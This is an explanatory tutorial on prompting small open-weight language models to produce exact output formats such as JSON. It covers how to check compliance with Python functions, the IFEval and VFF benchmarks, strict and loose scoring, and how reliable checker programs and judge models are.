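# Getting Small Language Models to Follow Output Formats, and Checking That They Do

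## What it means to ask a small language model for a format

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. When a person reads the output, its exact format seldom matters. But many businesses now build these models into other software, where the output goes to another program that accepts only one format.

Take an office supplier that receives orders by email. One message asks for twelve boxes of A4 paper and three staplers, to go to the Leeds office, and ends with the name Priya Nair. The supplier's stock system cannot read English. It reads JSON, a plain-text notation for data in which curly brackets enclose named fields. So the supplier passes the email to a language model with seven billion parameters (a "7B" model, small by current standards) and asks for this:

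```json
{
  "customer": "Priya Nair",
  "deliver_to": "Leeds office",
  "items": [
    {"product": "A4 paper, box", "quantity": 12},
    {"product": "stapler", "quantity": 3}
  ]
}
```

The model returns that object with every field correct, but puts an extra line above it that reads "Sure, here is the order in JSON format:". A human clerk would skip the line. The stock system starts reading at the first character, reaches a capital S where JSON doesn't allow one, and stops with an error, so the warehouse never gets the order.

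Real models produce replies that announce the requested output before giving it. *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints a reply that opens by saying JSON is about to follow, and marks it wrong for that reason. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google, 2023) uses code to skip openings such as "Sure, here it is:" when computing a second, more lenient score.

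### The request and its constraints

The supplier's instruction has two parts. The *request* is what the answer should be about or do, such as extract the order from this email. A *constraint* is an added requirement on the output, for instance that the reply be only JSON or that quantities be whole numbers. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, where they describe a prompt (the text a model receives) as a task *t* plus one or more output constraints *c*. Wang and colleagues build their prompts this way by taking a question from an existing collection and attaching one to three constraint templates with the blanks filled in, such as a template that names the language of the reply.

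A reply can get one part right and the other wrong. The reply with the polite opening fulfils the request but breaks a constraint. A reply in correctly formatted JSON that lists thirteen boxes of paper meets the constraints but doesn't fulfil the request, and it probably does more damage because the stock system will accept it.

The two parts can also conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice, although a good recipe repeats its ingredients. Wang and colleagues mention a long story with a limit of ten words, and checked their prompts by hand for such conflicts. Constraints can also conflict with each other, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of one that requires five paragraphs and another that requires fewer than twenty words. Anyone who writes prompts for a small model needs to check for these conflicts too, because failure on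 an impossible prompt is not evidence about the model.

Format following means meeting the constraints on form. It is narrower than instruction following, which also covers whether the answer is relevant, complete and true. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude invented facts from their study. They chose the narrower problem because 7B models handle ordinary instructions acceptably but struggle with exact formats, more so than larger models do. *FOFO* (2024), an early benchmark (a standard test set) for format following, found that a model's rank for content often differed from its rank for format, and it treats format following as a skill that may need its own training. Because the benchmark used a language model as its judge and covered models from early 2024, it is only modest evidence that the two skills are fully separate. Still, a pleasant conversation with a model is weak evidence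 that it will produce JSON a parser can read. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) argues that in software pipelines, following the format often matters more than the quality of the prose.

### What a program can check

A constraint is *verifiable* if a short program can decide whether an output meets it and will return the same verdict on the same output every time. Zhou and colleagues, who popularized the idea as "verifiable instructions", list 25 types. Five familiar ones illustrate how simple the checks can be.

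| Constraint | What the program does |
|---|---|
| The whole reply is JSON | Passes the reply to a standard JSON parser and tests for an error |
| At most 100 words | Splits the text at the spaces and counts the pieces |
| "Invoice" appears at least twice | Searches for the word and counts the matches |
| No commas | Searches for the comma character |
| The whole reply is in Spanish | Runs a language detector and compares its answer with "Spanish" |

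The check in the last row is the least reliable, because a language detector estimates from patterns of letters and words and can misjudge a reply of three words. The other checks are imperfect too, and Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are verifiable in every case. Suppose an email must end with a fixed postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold. A plain text search misses it because of the asterisks that mark the bold type, though most readers would say the model followed the instruction.

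Even so, a program can check outputs with very little compute, and anyone can reproduce the results. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) lists scale and reproducibility as the advantages of programmatic checks over judgments by a language model.

Counting or searching the words in a response cannot show whether its tone is right. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with an unclear standard. Persuasiveness is even harder to check because it depends on the reader. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, separate logical constraints from semantic ones, which depend on meaning, and note that violations of instructions are often hard to observe.

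Format constraints and constraints that a program can check overlap only in part. *EIFBENCH* (2025) sorts constraints into content, situation (the audience, for example), style and format. *VerIF* (2025) treats only length and keywords as "hard" constraints, suited to checking by code. It groups format with style and content as "soft", because Python cannot easily verify some formats, such as a hierarchical arrangement of the text. Wang and colleagues, however, use functions to check the choice between active and passive voice. A constraint's category is therefore a poor guide to whether a program can check it, and the way to find out is to try writing one.

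When a program can't check a constraint, people often replace it with one that a program can check. For example, "Be persuasive" becomes "name the discount in the first sentence and stay under 80 words". Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations in their field also tend to use variants of user constraints that are simple to implement. This is reasonable as long as everyone remembers that a pass only shows that the output met the substitute constraint.

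### Why people run small models

A model's *parameters* are the numbers, learned during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of them are *weights*, the strengths of the connections between the units of its network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an *open-weight* model as one whose weights the public can download and run on their own machines. Users of a closed model can only send text to the developer's servers. There is no agreed definition of "small". Sharma and Mehta use the word for models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. From here on, a small model means an open-weight model of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, unless another size is given.

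Size matters first because a model's weights have to fit in memory. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with seven billion parameters (7B) needs about 14 gigabytes. *Quantization* stores each number with fewer bits, at a small loss of precision. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used it to shrink a 7B model from 14.19 to 4.36 gibibytes. The shrunken model completed code in about 1.3 seconds on Apple's high-end laptop chips and in half a second on a gaming graphics card. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) calculates that even a 14B model at 4 bits needs only about 7 gigabytes for its weights and fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas the weights of a 32B model would fill all of that memory.

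Privacy is usually the first reason people give for running a small language model locally. Clinical notes are a clear example. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) explains that a clinic that sends notes to an outside service needs institutional review, contractual safeguards and legal compliance, while a large model on the clinic's own premises may need more hardware than a dental school, for example, can afford. A small local model avoids both obstacles. Individuals and small organisations can now run one with free tools such as Ollama and llama.cpp, according to *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), which adds that months of daily use can consume as much energy as a household appliance. A local model does not guarantee privacy by itself, however. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) notes that logs, unprotected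 disks and software that reports usage data to its maker can still compromise it.

Whether running a model locally saves money depends heavily on volume. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) measured an 8B model on consumer graphics cards. For short prompts, electricity cost between $0.001 and $0.005 per million tokens (the word-pieces in which models read and write), against roughly $0.20 for the cheapest cloud services in January 2026. The electricity figure excludes the price of the card. At 30 million tokens a day, a $500 card pays for itself in 73 days against one of those services, and a $2,000 card in 292. At 600 tokens per order email, including instructions and reply, that volume is 50,000 orders a day. At one million tokens a day, the $2,000 card would need about 24 years. For a modest office supplier, then, privacy is a better reason than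 cost to run the model locally, unless the business already has a suitable computer.

Speed also varies with the job. In the same measurements, the $500 card began each reply after about a third of a second when it was handling 64 short requests at once. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, it took nearly ten seconds. Order emails count as short prompts.

### How the reply comes out

A model writes its reply one *token* at a time. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, and adds it to the text that the model uses for the next step. The loop ends when the model generates an end token or reaches a length limit.

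Many format problems start in this token-by-token loop. Nothing in it counts words or ensures that an open bracket gets closed. It also never revises earlier tokens, so a reply that starts with "Sure" can't be pure JSON.

*Temperature* controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before it computes the probabilities, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose the reply to the order email can start with only two tokens, an opening bracket or "Sure", and that at temperature 1 the bracket is four times as likely. The bracket then comes first in 80% of replies. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to sixteen to one, or 94%; at temperature 2 they fall to two to one, or 67%. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token. Sharma and Mehta recommend that setting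 for structured output, and in this example it would make every reply start with the bracket. But a low temperature only makes replies more repeatable, which helps when the most likely token is the right one. If "Sure" had been more likely, temperature 0 would have produced the same broken reply every time.

The supplier can also influence the scores through the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the end user normally doesn't see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each piece of text has a role (system, user or assistant) and a template joins the pieces into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between them. In the order job, the system prompt would contain the field names and the demand for bare JSON, and each new email would arrive as a user message. Because the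 system prompt is more text in the same sequence, it can make the bracket more likely but can't rule out "Sure".

### What training contributes

The behavior behind those scores comes from training, which happens in stages. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, so after this stage alone it only continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Later stages train it to answer the question instead.

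*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further on example prompts paired with good replies, so that it learns to produce similar replies. Lambert describes it as the stage "where we teach formatting".

Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In its common form, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), each example contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

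*Reinforcement learning* scores replies that the model generates and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score comes from a program that checks the reply, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A checker for a verifiable constraint can provide this score directly.

The stock system's error message may well originate in these stages. Lambert credits training on human preferences with the warm, engaging manner that people now expect of a chatbot. A friendly line before the answer fits that manner, but it can cause a JSON parser to fail.

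## Writing a program that checks the format

A *checker* is a program that returns pass or fail for one constraint on one output. To build one, a programmer states the constraint exactly, sets the values of its variables, writes a function that returns true or false, tests it on outputs that should pass and outputs that should fail, and then combines it with the functions for the other constraints. The code is usually short. Wording the constraint takes more care, and many of the errors described below began with the wording.

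### A checker for the order emails

Suppose the office supplier agrees prices with each customer, so the email now includes prices of £4.20 a box for the paper and £7.50 each for the staplers. The stock system needs these prices in a new field, `unit_price`.

"Return the order as JSON" leaves too much open for a program to check. May the model put a sentence before the JSON? Is "£4.20" an acceptable price, or does the system need a plain number? An exact version makes four demands:

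1. The whole reply is one JSON object, with nothing before or after it.
2. The object has exactly the fields `customer`, `deliver_to` and `items`, and each item has exactly the fields `product`, `quantity` and `unit_price`.
3. Quantities are whole numbers, prices are numbers, and the remaining values are text.
4. The list contains exactly *n* items.

The test email orders two products, so *n* is 2. Nobody has counted the products in a live email in advance, so the supplier can only require at least one item. The prompt also has to state all of these requirements, because failing a model for breaking an unstated rule measures nothing useful.

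In Python, the functions fit on one screen:

```python
import json

ORDER_FIELDS = {"customer", "deliver_to", "items"}
ITEM_FIELDS = {"product", "quantity", "unit_price"}

def is_json_object(reply):
    try:
        return type(json.loads(reply)) is dict
    except ValueError:
        return False

def has_fields(reply):
    order = json.loads(reply)
    return (set(order) == ORDER_FIELDS
            and type(order["items"]) is list
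            and all(type(item) is dict and set(item) == ITEM_FIELDS
                    for item in order["items"]))

def has_types(reply):
    order = json.loads(reply)
    return (type(order["customer"]) is str
            and type(order["deliver_to"]) is str
            and all(type(item["product"]) is str
                    and type(item["quantity"]) is int
                    and type(item["unit_price"]) in (int, float)
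                    for item in order["items"]))

def has_n_items(reply, n):
    return len(json.loads(reply)["items"]) == n

def passes(reply, n):
    return (is_json_object(reply) and has_fields(reply)
            and has_types(reply) and has_n_items(reply, n))
```

`json.loads` is Python's standard JSON parser. It raises an error on text that isn't JSON, and `is_json_object` turns that error into a fail. The final function combines the other four by a rule that Wang and colleagues write as a product:

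I(y) = F₁(y) × F₂(y) × … × F_c(y)

Here *y* is the output, *c* is the number of constraints, and each *F* equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A single 0 makes the product 0, so an output passes only if it meets every constraint. The order of the checks matters in the code, though not in the product, because Python's `and` stops at the first false value. Putting the parse check first keeps `has_fields` from crashing on a reply that doesn't parse.

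The table shows the result for five replies to the test email.

| Reply | JSON object | Fields | Types | Two items | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| The same order inside Markdown fences | 0 | not run | not run | not run | fail |
| The same order after the line "Sure, here is the order in JSON format:" | 0 | not run | not run | not run | fail |
| The paper's price given as `"4.20"`, in quotation marks | 1 | 1 | 0 | not run | fail |
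| The paper's price given as `42.00` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass |

Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting that marks a block of code with fences, which are lines of three backticks. A chat window displays a fenced block as a box, but a JSON parser stops at the first backtick. A price in quotation marks parses, so only the type check catches it. JSON treats the quoted price as text, and a stock system that tries to multiply it by twelve may stop or produce nonsense.

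The last reply passes although its price is ten times the one agreed with the customer, because no function compares the price with the email. `has_types` only tests whether the price is a number, and 42.00 is one. The supplier could add a function with the correct price as its variable for the test email, but this wouldn't work for new emails, which have no correct price on file because extracting it is the model's job.

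### Testing the checker

These five replies test the checker poorly because none of them makes `has_fields` or `has_n_items` return false. If either function returned true for every reply it received, the table would be the same. The test set also needs a reply with a missing field, one with an extra field, one with three items and one with an empty list.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a more thorough test of a set of checks on program code. The researchers wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs, and the checks caught fifteen. The one they missed rearranged a list that belonged to the caller. The only check for that fault used a list that was already in order, so the program left it unchanged. The tests for the order checker could have the same weakness. If every test reply with a price of the wrong type has it in the first item, a faulty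 function that examines only the first item will pass them all.

The same researchers looked for the opposite fault, checks with no basis in the task specification, by trying to trace each check to a sentence in it. Two checks that they could not trace still ended up in the paid runs. In the order checker, the ban on extra fields is the requirement most likely to be missing from the prompt.

Python's parser also accepts the bare word `NaN` ("not a number") as a numeric value, although standard JSON does not allow it. `{"unit_price": NaN}` would therefore pass the type check and could still stop the stock system. It is safest to run the test replies through the stock system's own parser as well.

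### IFEval

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to general chat prompts in a benchmark called IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval). Its 25 types of constraint fall into nine groups:

| Group | Constraint types |
|---|---|
| Keywords | include given words; use a word *N* times; avoid given words; use a letter *N* times |
| Language | write the whole reply in one language |
| Length | number of paragraphs; number of words; number of sentences; number of paragraphs plus the first word of one of them |
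| Content | a postscript; at least *N* placeholders in square brackets |
| Format | exactly *N* bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; one of several fixed answers; at least *N* highlighted passages; *N* labelled sections; JSON |
| Combination | repeat the request before answering; give two different responses |
| Letter case | all capitals; all lower case; a set number of words in capitals |
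| Start and end | finish with a given phrase; put quotation marks around the whole reply |
| Punctuation | no commas |

The benchmark has 541 prompts. Zhou and colleagues first attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". They then used a language model, given a few worked examples, to find illogical combinations and removed them. They had a model rephrase the remaining prompts so that a good score would not merely reflect familiarity with one wording. Finally, they read and edited each prompt.

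In the data file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, each prompt has a list of constraint identifiers and a list of arguments, which are the values of the variables. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a current version of the benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example prompt. The model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. The software uses the prompt's three identifiers, for punctuation, highlighting and word count, to choose which functions to run. The arguments supply the numbers 300 and 3.

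Google Research published the functions together with tests, which show many small decisions about what the constraints mean. Bullet points may start with an asterisk or a hyphen, but an asterisk in the middle of a line doesn't count. A ban on the word "gene" doesn't rule out "generative", and two identical responses don't count as two responses. Some checks are lenient. When a prompt demands one of three fixed answers, "My answer is no." passes even with two more sentences after it, and a title can come at the end of the reply. Someone whose software needs the bare answer or an opening title would have to modify these functions.

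### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring runs each function on the reply as written. Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring because strict scoring fails some replies that most readers would accept, such as a reply whose required postscript is in bold.

The loose version makes three kinds of edit: it deletes Markdown's marks for bold and italic type, deletes the first line, or deletes the last line. All combinations of these edits, including no edit at all, produce eight versions of the reply:

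- the reply as written, the reply without its first line, the reply without its last line, and the reply without either;
- the same four versions with every asterisk deleted.

A constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions of the reply passes. Asterisks are the only marks that Google Research's scoring code removes, so underscores, heading marks and backticks stay. The code automatically fails an empty version, because otherwise a one-line reply with commas could pass "no commas" once its only line was removed.

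Loose scoring changes two of the five results for the order emails from fail to pass. Deleting the first line removes "Sure, here is the order in JSON format:", and deleting the first and last lines removes the fences if they are on those lines. A reply with both the sentence and the fences still fails, because the program deletes at most one line from each end. The reply with the price in quotation marks fails under either method.

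But the stock system reads the reply as written, so the strict score is the relevant one for the supplier unless its own software makes the same edits before passing the reply on. In that case, the checker should make exactly those edits.

Loose scoring also passes some replies that break a constraint. Zhou and colleagues mention word limits. A reply of 105 words breaks a limit of 100, but it passes if its first line has at least five words. Similarly, if the prompt demands exactly four bullet points and the reply consists of five, the version without the first line has four and passes.

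The scoring code also tests each constraint separately, so different constraints can pass on different versions of a reply. Suppose a reply must contain at least 300 words and end with a set phrase. The model writes 305 words, but the last ten are a farewell on a new line after the phrase. The full reply meets the word count, and the version without its last line ends correctly but has only 295 words. The loose score counts both constraints as met, although no single version meets both. A comment in the code calls the loose result an upper bound, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as a complement to the strict one.

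Strict and loose scores differed modestly in the original tests. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% and 47.0%. Most failures were therefore caused by something other than a polite opening or bold type. That may not hold for JSON, where one extra line makes the whole reply invalid.

### VFF

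Wang and colleagues designed their dataset, VFF (Verifiable Format Following), so that a program could produce large numbers of prompts. Its basic unit has three parts: a constraint text with a blank, a set of candidate values for the blank, and a Python function that checks the result. For example, in the text that sets the language of the reply, the values are English, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and the function runs a language detector.

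The team wrote 16 of these triples by hand, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and kept about 60 after checking them. They fall into six categories: word count, content, punctuation, structure (including JSON), grammar, and the format of numbers such as times. Some of the functions need very little code. The word-limit function splits the reply at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the total with 30, 50 or 100. It can also return a graded score, so that a reply of 120 words against a limit of 100 scores 0.8 instead of failing. The JSON function only passes the reply to Python's parser, so it fails any reply inside a code fence, even though at least one IFEval prompt explicitly allows fences. It also passes a reply that is just the number 42, because a lone number is valid JSON.

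The requests come from Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 questions and tasks that an earlier OpenAI model generated. A program randomly pairs them with one to three constraints. The number of constraints is the prompt's level, and the product rule combines their functions. For each level, Wang and colleagues made 10,000 prompts for training and 7,000 for testing. They estimate that the method could produce about 60,000 prompts at level 1 and over two million at level 3.

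One of the level-3 prompts asks for five questions for a job interview. Every sentence must begin with a word that starts with A, and the reply must have exactly six paragraphs and between 50 and 110 words. A failed reply begins nearly every sentence with "Amazingly" and has eight paragraphs. The reply that Wang and colleagues print as a success meets all three constraints but contains only four questions. The functions don't check the number of questions because it is part of the request, and they test only the constraints.

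Random pairing can produce prompts that make little sense. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate 100 prompts on five-point scales:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, human rating | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Conflict, GPT-4 rating | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Difficulty, human rating | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The paper describes the conflicts as low, which is fair for level 1. But the rise from 1.0 to 2.0 means that some of the extra failures at level 3 probably come from awkward prompts rather than weak models. The averages also don't show whether many prompts conflict slightly or a few are impossible to satisfy.

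Pyatkin and colleagues took more precautions. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 further constraint types and only 300 prompts, and people checked that the request and the constraint fit together in every prompt. For their much larger training set, they kept a dictionary of constraints that contradict each other, so that the program never combined them in the same prompt. The dictionary doesn't catch conflicts between a constraint and the request.

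### What counts as a word, a sentence or a language

A checker needs a definition for every unit it counts, and the everyday definition is usually too loose. If a program splits text at the spaces, as VFF's word-limit function does, "12 boxes – A4" has four words, because the dash counts as a word. If it instead counts unbroken runs of letters and digits, it correctly ignores the dash but counts "don't" as two words. Either rule works for a long reply well inside its limit, but near the limit the choice of rule can change whether the reply passes.

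Punctuation can cause much larger errors when a program counts one particular word. Vassar's *Assignment 1*, a programming exercise on the text of *Alice in Wonderland*, gives students a simple counter that finds only 24 of the 57 occurrences of "hatter", because it treats "hatter" with a comma attached as a different word. If the constraint was to use "invoice" at least twice, a checker with this flaw would fail a reply that contained "Invoice:" twice.

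Sentences are harder to identify because full stops also appear in abbreviations. "Ship 12 boxes to Dr. Nair at 3 p.m. on Friday." is one sentence with four full stops. NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing language, includes a sentence splitter called Punkt, which uses a separate model for each language. The default is English, so a programmer checking replies in Spanish has to change the setting.

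Names and brands can mislead a language detector, especially in a short reply. One of Google Research's tests requires "Desayunamos en McDonald's hoy" ("We're having breakfast at McDonald's today") to count as Spanish, but one sentence is weak evidence about other short replies. Orders would be especially hard to classify, since a Spanish customer's order would still have English field names. The supplier would do better to run the detector only on the text values, or to skip it.

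### When the prompt and the checker disagree

Even a function without bugs gives wrong verdicts if it tests something other than the prompt's actual requirement. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published corrections to IFEval based on a manual review and complaints from its users. They list 49 prompts that needed a change, about 9% of the benchmark.

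Most of the changes are clarifications. Twenty-nine of the original prompts called for a reply in all capitals or all lower case without naming a language, but the checking function also requires English, so a reply in German capitals would have followed the prompt and failed the check. Four prompts called for two responses, but the function requires two different ones. Another called for at least five sections, but the function requires exactly five. Three required a reply entirely in a language such as Swahili but also required it to include English words.

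Other faults were more serious. In five prompts, the wording contradicted the checking function's arguments. One asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the function passed only replies with fewer than six, so any reply that obeyed the prompt failed. Six more prompts were impossible to follow because they told the model to repeat a request word for word and to use no commas, although the request contained commas. Another prompt required at least four "#" characters for the hashtags in a tweet, but because of a programming error the function could count only the letters a to z.

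The 11 contradictory or impossible prompts make up 2% of IFEval. They make little difference when judging Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that scored 73% in Dong and colleagues' tests. They matter more for GPT-5, which scored 95.9% and so could improve by only about 4 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues had read every prompt before publication, so careful reading isn't enough to find these faults. Dong and colleagues automated the search when they generated new prompts. They gave a language model the prompt, the arguments and the code of the function, and asked it to flag any mismatch. It caught 898 of 900 cases with deliberately planted errors. They had refined its instructions on those same cases, so the rate may be lower on new ones. They also tuned it to flag too much rather than too little, so a person still has to review what it flags. For someone with a dozen constraints, this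 precaution takes little effort.

Some format instructions are too vague for a function to check. Wang, Zhou and Ding argue in *FMBench* (2026), a benchmark for Markdown, that a document can be technically valid and still have inconsistent heading levels or mix prose and code in a confusing way. A true-or-false function can't check "Organize the answer clearly" until someone turns it into specific rules, such as requiring a second-level heading in every section and allowing lists to go no more than two levels deep.

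### How often checkers are wrong

Wang and colleagues compared their functions with human judgment on 200 samples and found them 100% accurate. Other audits have found errors. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, compared 100 verdicts with human judgment and found 92 correct. All eight errors were *false failures*, where the program failed a reply that a person would pass. The program gave 47 fails, so about one in six was wrong. In one case, it failed a reply that contained enough connecting words because its list of them was incomplete. None of the 53 passes was wrong, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-pass rate of around 5%.

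*Logical AI OS* (2026) reports a much worse result for constraints on structure, such as the number of items or the presence of a title. Of 94 fails, 49 were checker errors, 15 came from misreading the prompt, and 30 were correct. The program didn't recognize numbered lists as lists or first lines as titles. It also didn't count the elements of a JSON array as items, an error that would have failed every correct order in the supplier's test. Checks on length and forbidden characters were largely reliable, and a sample of 60 passes contained no measurement errors. Two AI models did the auditing and agreed on 87% of the verdicts, so the exact counts are uncertain, but their disagreement is too small to explain why errors were so much more common among the fails than the passes.

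Programs that check answers to mathematics problems show a similar pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but that on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers. Settings that look trivial can greatly affect the results. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of a set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the originals. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have handled.

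A low score from a new checker is therefore a reason to read a sample of the failed replies before blaming the model. False passes also happen, and they are harder to notice because nobody has a reason to look at a reply that passed. The same review describes a checker that accepted answers off by up to one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, so an order for 12,001 envelopes would match one for 12,000.

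## When a program can judge and when a judge model is needed

A *judge model* is a language model that decides whether another model's output meets a requirement. It can decide whether a letter to a customer sounds polite, which a function that counts or searches cannot do. It is usually the wrong tool for checking whether a reply is a single JSON object with the right fields, even though the supplier could paste in the reply and get an answer in plain English without any programming.

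### Python against GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues also gave the 200 samples on which their functions had matched human judgment every time to two judge models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Agreement with people | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 100% | 0.52 seconds | none |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 205 seconds | $2.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 100 seconds | $0.01 |

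If half the samples were passes, guessing would score 50%, so 59% is poor. The time and cost are small at this scale but grow with the number of prompts. At the same rates, scoring all 21,000 of VFF's test prompts once would take GPT-4o about six hours and cost $250, while Python would need less than a minute.

The team also gave each judge the same question and reply 50 times. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o's verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of items and GPT-4o-mini's on 33%. At a temperature of 1.0, the figures rose to 48% and 52%. This is a strict test, because an item that draws a stray verdict once in 50 queries on average would count as inconsistent 64% of the time. But at the low temperature GPT-4o's verdicts flipped about ten times per series of 50, too often to be explained by occasional stray answers.

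Python's perfect score is limited evidence of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues wrote the functions and also defined what counted as correct, so raters applying the same definitions would be expected to agree with the code. They included only constraints that a function could check, so the comparison doesn't cover qualities such as politeness. A true error rate of about 1.5% could also still produce 200 verdicts without a mistake. The result does show that these two judges were unreliable on simple formats, though both date from 2024.

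### Newer judges on format constraints

Later models do better but still make many mistakes on things a program can count. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 160 prompts from an older benchmark whose constraints code can verify. For each prompt, the judge has to pick the one reply out of four that follows the instructions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash picked correctly in 79% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 71%, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 in 68%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in only 29%.

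Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, break down accuracy by type of requirement:

| Judge | Format and structure | Limits on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| o3-mini | 84.9% | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.1% | 86.6% |

GPT-4o's scores are close to the 70% in the VFF test, although the prompts and labels are different. These items are harder than average because Pan and colleagues ran four judges over every checklist and removed each item on which all four agreed. Language models also supplied the reference labels, and in a sample, people agreed with only 85% of them. The best scores in the table may therefore be near the highest that the labels allow. The strongest judges in either study date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

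A strong model can still help with format constraints by writing code to check them. *VerIF* tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge on pairs of replies, one of which broke only constraints that code can check. It identified the better reply in 19.7% of pairs, with ties presumably counted as failures. Model-generated code for each constraint reached 60.6%. The researchers later had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checking functions for their training data, read through them and found almost no errors, so the model was evidently far more reliable at writing a word-count check than at judging word counts by reading.

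Judge models have also become more consistent. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for the same verdicts five times at temperature 1.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 2.9% of constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6.6% and GPT-5.2 on 9.5%. When Haiku and GPT-5.2 wrote out their reasoning first, both rates rose above 14%. Two models small enough to run on modest hardware changed their verdicts much more often, Qwen3.5-4B on 24% of constraints and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. These rates come from only five repeats, so they are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' figures.

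Lee and colleagues found that rearranging the judge's prompt at temperature 0 changed between 3% and 9% of the commercial models' verdicts. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rate was 10.5%, or 27.6% when they also counted outputs they could not parse. They had asked for verdicts in JSON, so a small judge can make the same formatting errors it is supposed to detect.

A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, but a judge that always returned "yes" would score 100% on that measure.

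### Splitting a request into yes-or-no items

Judge models are still needed because programs can't check many real requirements. Lee and colleagues sorted 653 constraints from two benchmarks by the kind of judgment each needs. Only about 24% of the labels were for required words, numerical limits or format. The rest covered things like whether the reply contained the right information, stayed true to a source text, or had the right style. On pairs of replies that differed only in style or content, *VerIF*'s code chose correctly 13% of the time, and its best judge did so 48% of the time.

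Asking a judge whether a reply follows a long prompt compresses many decisions into one. Benchmarks now usually split the prompt into a checklist, also called a *rubric*, of items that each have a yes-or-no answer. InfoBench, from 2024, popularized this approach. In one example that Lee and colleagues adapted from it, the prompt asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The checklist has three items:

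1. Does the text consist of exactly two sentences?
2. Does it avoid the letter "e"?
3. Is it grammatical, with valid words?

The reply is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It passes the first and third items but fails the second because of "near", "lone" and "tree". InfoBench's score is the share of items met, here two out of three. A one-line program could check the second item, but the third needs a judge model.

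FollowBench, also from 2024, starts with a base instruction and adds constraints step by step, with each level keeping all the earlier ones. It checks responses with Python scripts and a language model judge. Adding constraints gradually shows at what point a model starts to drop requirements, which a single score for the finished prompt would not reveal.

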